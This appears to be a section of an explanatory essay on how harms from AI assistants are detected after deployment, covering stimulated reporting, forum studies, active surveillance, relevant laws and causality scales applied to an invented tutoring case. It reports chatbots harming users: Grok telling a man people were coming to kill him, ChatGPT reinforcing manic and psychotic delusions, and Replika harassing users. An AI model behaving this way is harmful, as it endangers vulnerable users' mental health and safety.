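Reports rise tenfold even though harm falls by a fifth. Asking people when their problem began would let the developer set aside the 60 older cases. But reports of new cases would still have quadrupled, because the share of people reporting them rose from 1% to 5%. To see that the new version was safer, the developer would need a measure that doesn't depend on whom users blame. Reports can also fall when journalists lose interest, even though nobody has fixed anything.

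Drug safety researchers call this stimulated reporting. In 2007 the manufacturer of Eltroxin, a thyroid hormone tablet, changed the tablet's inactive ingredients and appearance in New Zealand, but not the hormone. New Zealand's reporting centre had received 14 reports of side effects from Eltroxin in the previous 30 years. It received more than 1,400 in the 18 months after the change, nearly 2,000 times the earlier rate. The psychologist Kate Faasse and colleagues found that after television coverage, reports rose most for the symptoms the news had mentioned.

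Some patients may really have felt worse on the new tablets. But tiredness and weight gain are common in people with thyroid disease, and the coverage gave patients a new explanation for old symptoms. The new explanation was probably often wrong in Eltroxin's case, but it seems to have been right for James. A regulator who saw only the number of reports couldn't tell these situations apart.

Databases of AI incidents have the same weakness when they rely on the news. Adam Hourican, a former civil servant in Northern Ireland, armed himself with a hammer one night in August 2025 because Grok had told him that people were coming to kill him. The BBC published his story in May 2026. The OECD's *AI Chatbot Grok Induces Delusions and Dangerous Behavior in User* (2026), an entry in the organisation's incident monitor, bases its classification on a press article. Someone who plotted such entries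 by date could easily mistake a rise in press coverage for a rise in harm.

### What people write in forums

Forums let researchers read about harm that nobody has reported to a company. *My Replika Cheated on Me and She Liked It* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) analyses screenshots that users of the companion app Replika posted on Reddit between 2017 and 2023. Two researchers labelled 2,000 of them, and GPT-4o labelled the rest. Of 35,390 conversation excerpts, 29.3% contained harmful behaviour by the chatbot, most often harassment or violence. In one of these, a user says their daughter has been bullied, and Replika changes the subject to Monday.

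The screenshots don't show that Replika behaved harmfully in 29.3% of all its conversations. They came from about 10,000 people, roughly 0.1% of the more than 10 million users the app had by 2023, who chose which moments to share. Some gave Replika imaginary weapons to see what it would do. People also tend to post harms that are obvious from a single screenshot, which are the harms they are least likely to blame on themselves.

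A forum's purpose affects what its members discuss. *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025) analysed 1,506 posts from a Reddit community for people with AI companions. It found no mention of harm in 71.0% of the posts, and emotional dependency or addiction in 9.5%. People who didn't mention harm may still have been harmed, since most posts in a community about relationships have no reason to discuss harm.

In *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse*, Zhu, Coifman and Jin (2026) collected 2,428 posts from two communities about the dangers of AI and chatbot addiction. They put 38.57% of posts under "self-regulation difficulties", which include dependency, relapse and coping strategies. However, the counts behind their percentages add up to only 1,185, so the figure describes at most about half of the posts they collected. They also acknowledge that people who stop using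 chatbots without posting about it are probably under-represented.

The addiction forum is still useful for finding self-blame, because people can describe a harm there without accusing anyone. Someone who writes "I can't stop" may think the whole problem is a lack of willpower. One person in the study had been dependent on AI for about a year and felt "so much guilt and shame" after a distressing reply from a chatbot. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026) is about teenagers who rely too much on companion chatbots, and it also describes users judging themselves for their dependence. One user had given up sleep, schoolwork and contact with people.

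Unlike these users, the statistics student doesn't know that AI is part of her problem, so she is more likely to post in a forum for struggling students, under a title such as "Is it normal to understand everything and still fail?" Researchers could use the outcome-first question there too, by searching for people who did well on homework and badly in exams, then asking how they had studied.

The way researchers filter and sort posts can also hide self-blame. *Towards Trustworthy AI* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2025) studied posts and comments about seven chatbots from 51 Reddit communities. The researchers collected top-ranking posts and kept only comments of more than ten words, to remove replies such as "lol" and "thanks". That rule would also remove a comment such as "I'm just too stupid for this". They sorted the rest into seven categories from a US government framework, such as reliability,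 fairness and privacy. Unreliable performance was the most common complaint. All seven categories describe faults in the system, so there is no obvious category for a post by someone who thinks the system worked perfectly and the failure was their own.

### Proposals for finding harm actively

The most ambitious model for active surveillance is Sentinel, which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) built after Congress told it in 2007 to develop ways of detecting drug risks from health records. Insurers and health systems keep their own records in a common format, so the FDA can send them all the same question, such as how many people had a serious bleed within 90 days of starting one drug compared with another. Each organisation runs the analysis on its own records and returns a summary, which lets the FDA detect a risk even if no patient or doctor suspected the drug.

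A version for AI tutors would compare the exam results of students who used different tutors. Universities have the results and developers know which students used which tutor, so an independent body would have to link the two, with the students' permission, and publish only totals. This is harder than for drugs, because an insurer's records can contain both the prescription and the bleed, but no university record lists the assistants a student has used. Students also switch between products and share accounts. A trial at a few universities that give all their students the same tutor would avoid much of this.

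In *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (2024), Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop propose more broadly that governments connect information about how people use AI with information about incidents and effects on society, drawing on how other industries share data. This connection matters for harms that users blame on themselves, because a usage log or a failed exam alone doesn't look like an AI incident.

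Other proposals would create independent places to report harm. Dai, Raji and colleagues proposed a system for pooling individual reports, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, called for a government incident reporting system in 2024. An independent centre could help people who don't trust the company or are ashamed to contact it. But it would miss the statistics student unless its staff also looked for cases, as Brisson did.

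Researchers also need access to the information companies already have. A member of the expert council on wellbeing that OpenAI appointed told The Observer that council members didn't know how the company had arrived at its estimate of more than half a million users a week with possible signs of psychosis or mania. OpenAI hasn't disclosed how it detects these signs. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposes that companies promise they won't sue researchers who test their systems in good faith or suspend their accounts. This would make it easier to find bad behaviour by a model, but learning what happened to users requires access to records of use and outcomes.

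### What the law requires

Most legal duties begin when a company learns of a harm. Few make it look for one.

| Rule | Whom it covers | Must anyone look for harm? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 72 | Providers of high-risk systems, in many cases from December 2027 | Partly: they must actively collect data on how the system performs |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | The same providers | No: they must report serious incidents and then investigate them |
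| California's SB 243, as enacted in 2025 | Operators of companion chatbots | Partly: they must measure suicidal thoughts, but not other harm |
| UK Yellow Card scheme | Medicines and medical devices, including some digital mental health tools | No: it receives reports from the public and professionals |

Article 72 of the EU AI Act comes closest to requiring active surveillance. Providers must "actively and systematically collect, document and analyse relevant data" throughout a system's life, from the organisations that use it or from other sources. But they collect this data to check that the system still complies with the Act, and they write their own monitoring plans. The developer of an AI tutor could therefore track whether its solutions were correct without ever asking how students did in their exams.

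The Act might not cover the statistics tutor anyway. Its list of high-risk uses in education includes evaluating what students have learned, even if only to guide their studies, but it may not include a tutor that just answers questions. A failed exam is also unlikely to be a "serious incident" under Article 73, which mainly covers deaths, serious damage to health, property or the environment, and breaches of fundamental rights.

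SB 243 requires operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for dealing with suicidal thoughts. From July 2027 they must also report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services, and use evidence-based methods to measure suicidal thoughts. The number of referrals could rise because more people are in danger or because the chatbot has become better at detecting danger, and it leaves out anyone who gets worse without mentioning it. The law also excludes chatbots that companies use only for purposes such as customer service, so it probably doesn't cover a tutor that isn't designed for companionship.

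The Yellow Card scheme relies on spontaneous reports, so it has the usual gaps of that method. A mental health app counts as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose or treat a condition, but a general assistant usually doesn't, even if millions of people confide in it. Separate rules that took effect in Great Britain in June 2025 require makers of medical devices to monitor their products in use. A maker that followed up its patients under those rules could find people who got worse and blamed their illness, whereas the Yellow Card scheme alone would miss them unless one of them suspected the app.

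### Judging a single case

Once someone has found a possible case, they have to judge what part the assistant played in the harm. The evidence is much the same as what doctors use to judge whether a drug caused a reaction: the timing, what happened when the patient stopped or restarted the drug, other possible causes, records from the time, and similar cases.

*First Episode Mania with Delusions of Grandeur and Reference* (Østergaard, 2026) describes a man in his twenties who used ChatGPT intensely while writing his master's thesis. Over eight weeks he developed severe mania and came to believe he could predict the stock market and protect Europe from American tariffs. ChatGPT consistently reinforced these beliefs. Neither he nor his family had any history of mental illness, and doctors found no drug use or physical disease. Seven months after leaving hospital he had no symptoms and was working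 full time.

The timing and the lack of another obvious cause support Østergaard's conclusion that chatbots can lead to severe delusions. But mania often first appears in early adulthood, and finishing a thesis can be stressful. Mania also makes people sleep less and talk more, so some of the intense use could have been an early symptom. *You're Not Crazy*, another case report (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025), raises the related question of whether chatbots cause new psychosis or worsen an existing illness. UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis* describes a woman who thought a chatbot could help her reach her dead brother. She had used it heavily, but she had also gone several days without sleep, which can itself bring on psychosis.

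Whether someone recovers after they stop using a chatbot is unreliable evidence of whether it harmed them. Østergaard's patient recovered, but he had also received medication and hospital care, which could explain the recovery. Taka stopped using ChatGPT because he felt it was controlling his mind, but his delusions continued and his manic behaviour got worse. ChatGPT may still have triggered the episode, since psychosis can continue after its trigger is gone. Relapse after restarting is stronger evidence of harm, though it would be unethical to ask anyone to restart as a test. Brooks says that some members of the support group have gone back to their chatbot and relapsed.

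A transcript can show who introduced an idea and whether the assistant encouraged it. Hourican had recorded many of his conversations and shared them with the BBC. Taka shared only some of his, and they don't cover the train journey when he says ChatGPT confirmed that there was a bomb in his bag. That part of his account depends on his memory of a time when he was delusional.

Medicine has two common ways to combine such evidence. The Naranjo scale, which Cláudio Naranjo and colleagues published in 1981, adds or subtracts points for the answers to ten questions. A total of 9 or more means the drug "definitely" caused the reaction, 5 to 8 "probably", 1 to 4 "possibly", and 0 or less that its role is doubtful. In the World Health Organization's system, assessors instead choose a category, such as "certain", "probable", "possible" or "unlikely", by comparing the case with a description of each.

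The questions from both systems transfer fairly well to AI tutors, though neither system was made for them. In an invented example, the statistics student passed an earlier module with 61% before she began using the tutor, then failed this exam with 34%. Her university made her resit it even though she was leaving the subject. She practised for six weeks without the tutor and got 55%.

| Naranjo's question, adapted | Evidence | Points |
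|---|---|---|
| Is there already conclusive evidence that such tutors can do this? | Bastani and colleagues' randomised trial | +1 |
| Did the harm come after she began using it? | She passed before and failed after | +2 |
| Did she improve when she stopped? | 55% in the resit | +1 |
| Did the harm return when she restarted? | She never restarted | 0 |
| Could something else alone have caused it? | She doubled her hours in a part-time job that term | −1 |
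| Did it also happen with a placebo? | No equivalent | 0 |
| Was there a toxic amount of the drug in her blood? | No equivalent | 0 |
| Was the harm worse with heavier use? | Her worst topics were those where she had asked for most solutions | +1 |
| Had a similar product affected her this way before? | No | 0 |
| Does objective evidence confirm the harm? | The exam mark | +1 |

The total is 5, just enough to conclude that the tutor "probably" caused her failure. Two of those points are weak, because people often do better in a resit whatever they change, and she may have asked for more help with the topics she already found hardest. Without those two points she would score 3, or "possible". If she hadn't taken on extra work, the answer about other causes would have earned 2 points instead of losing 1, raising the total from 5 to 8. Under the WHO system the case is "possible", because the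 extra work could also explain her failure.

None of the ten questions is about what the student thinks. Her belief that she is bad at statistics could still affect the score if an assessor counted "she didn't practise" as another cause. Whether it is one depends on why she didn't practise. If her notes from the earlier module are full of her own attempts, but she tried first in only 9 of her 212 requests to the tutor, the tutor may well have changed how she studied. The lack of practice would then be the way the tutor caused the harm, and it would be a mistake to count it as a separate cause.

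Trial results can give assessors a starting point for these judgements. In the earlier example, 24% of students failed with the tutor that gave solutions and 18% failed with the other, so at least a quarter of the first tutor's failures were due to its design. An assessor could therefore start with at least a 25% chance that the design caused a randomly chosen failure from that group, then raise or lower the estimate based on the evidence in the case.

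### Whether outreach plants blame

An investigator who contacts people who never complained may persuade them to blame an assistant that did nothing wrong. The Eltroxin reports show this risk is serious. A student who failed because she was ill could receive a letter about a faulty AI tutor, remember how much she had relied on it, and sincerely change her account of why she failed.

Support groups may add to this influence. People who join the Human Line group write an introduction and read other people's, and moderators say new members quickly see how much their stories have in common. This seems to help people recover, but it could also make their memories more alike. Legal interests may also influence the accounts, since the project works with lawyers who are suing AI companies and Brooks, its first employee, is a plaintiff against OpenAI. None of this makes the accounts false, but researchers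 should look for evidence from before the person joined the group.

Publicity doesn't persuade everyone, however. Brooks says that for every email from someone like Chad Nicholls, he gets another from a user who insists their own discovery is real. People with firm beliefs about what happened to them may be hard to convince of a different explanation, even a correct one.

The investigator can reduce the risk by starting with questions about the outcome. They should first record the person's own explanation of it, along with what the person has read or heard about similar cases. Old messages, marks and transcripts are particularly valuable because later publicity can't change them. The person who judges the case should have no stake in a lawsuit or in the product, and preferably shouldn't know whom the user blames.

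A developer could also measure how much its outreach itself causes people to blame the product. Suppose a trial has shown that one version of a tutor causes more failures than another. The developer sends the same neutral message to students who failed with each version, then asks them what they think went wrong. If 20% of those who used the worse version blame the tutor, compared with 5% of those who used the better one, the message may be helping people recognise a real difference. If the figures are 20% and 19%, most of the blame probably comes from the message.

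Investigators can hurt people by leading them to put too much blame on an AI. A student who decides that an AI tutor caused all of their problems may overlook a learning difficulty that a teacher could help with. Someone who blames a chatbot for all of a manic episode may refuse treatment for an illness that would return without it. An investigator who suspects that an assistant contributed to the harm should tell the person how uncertain this is and encourage them to keep getting help for the other possible causes.
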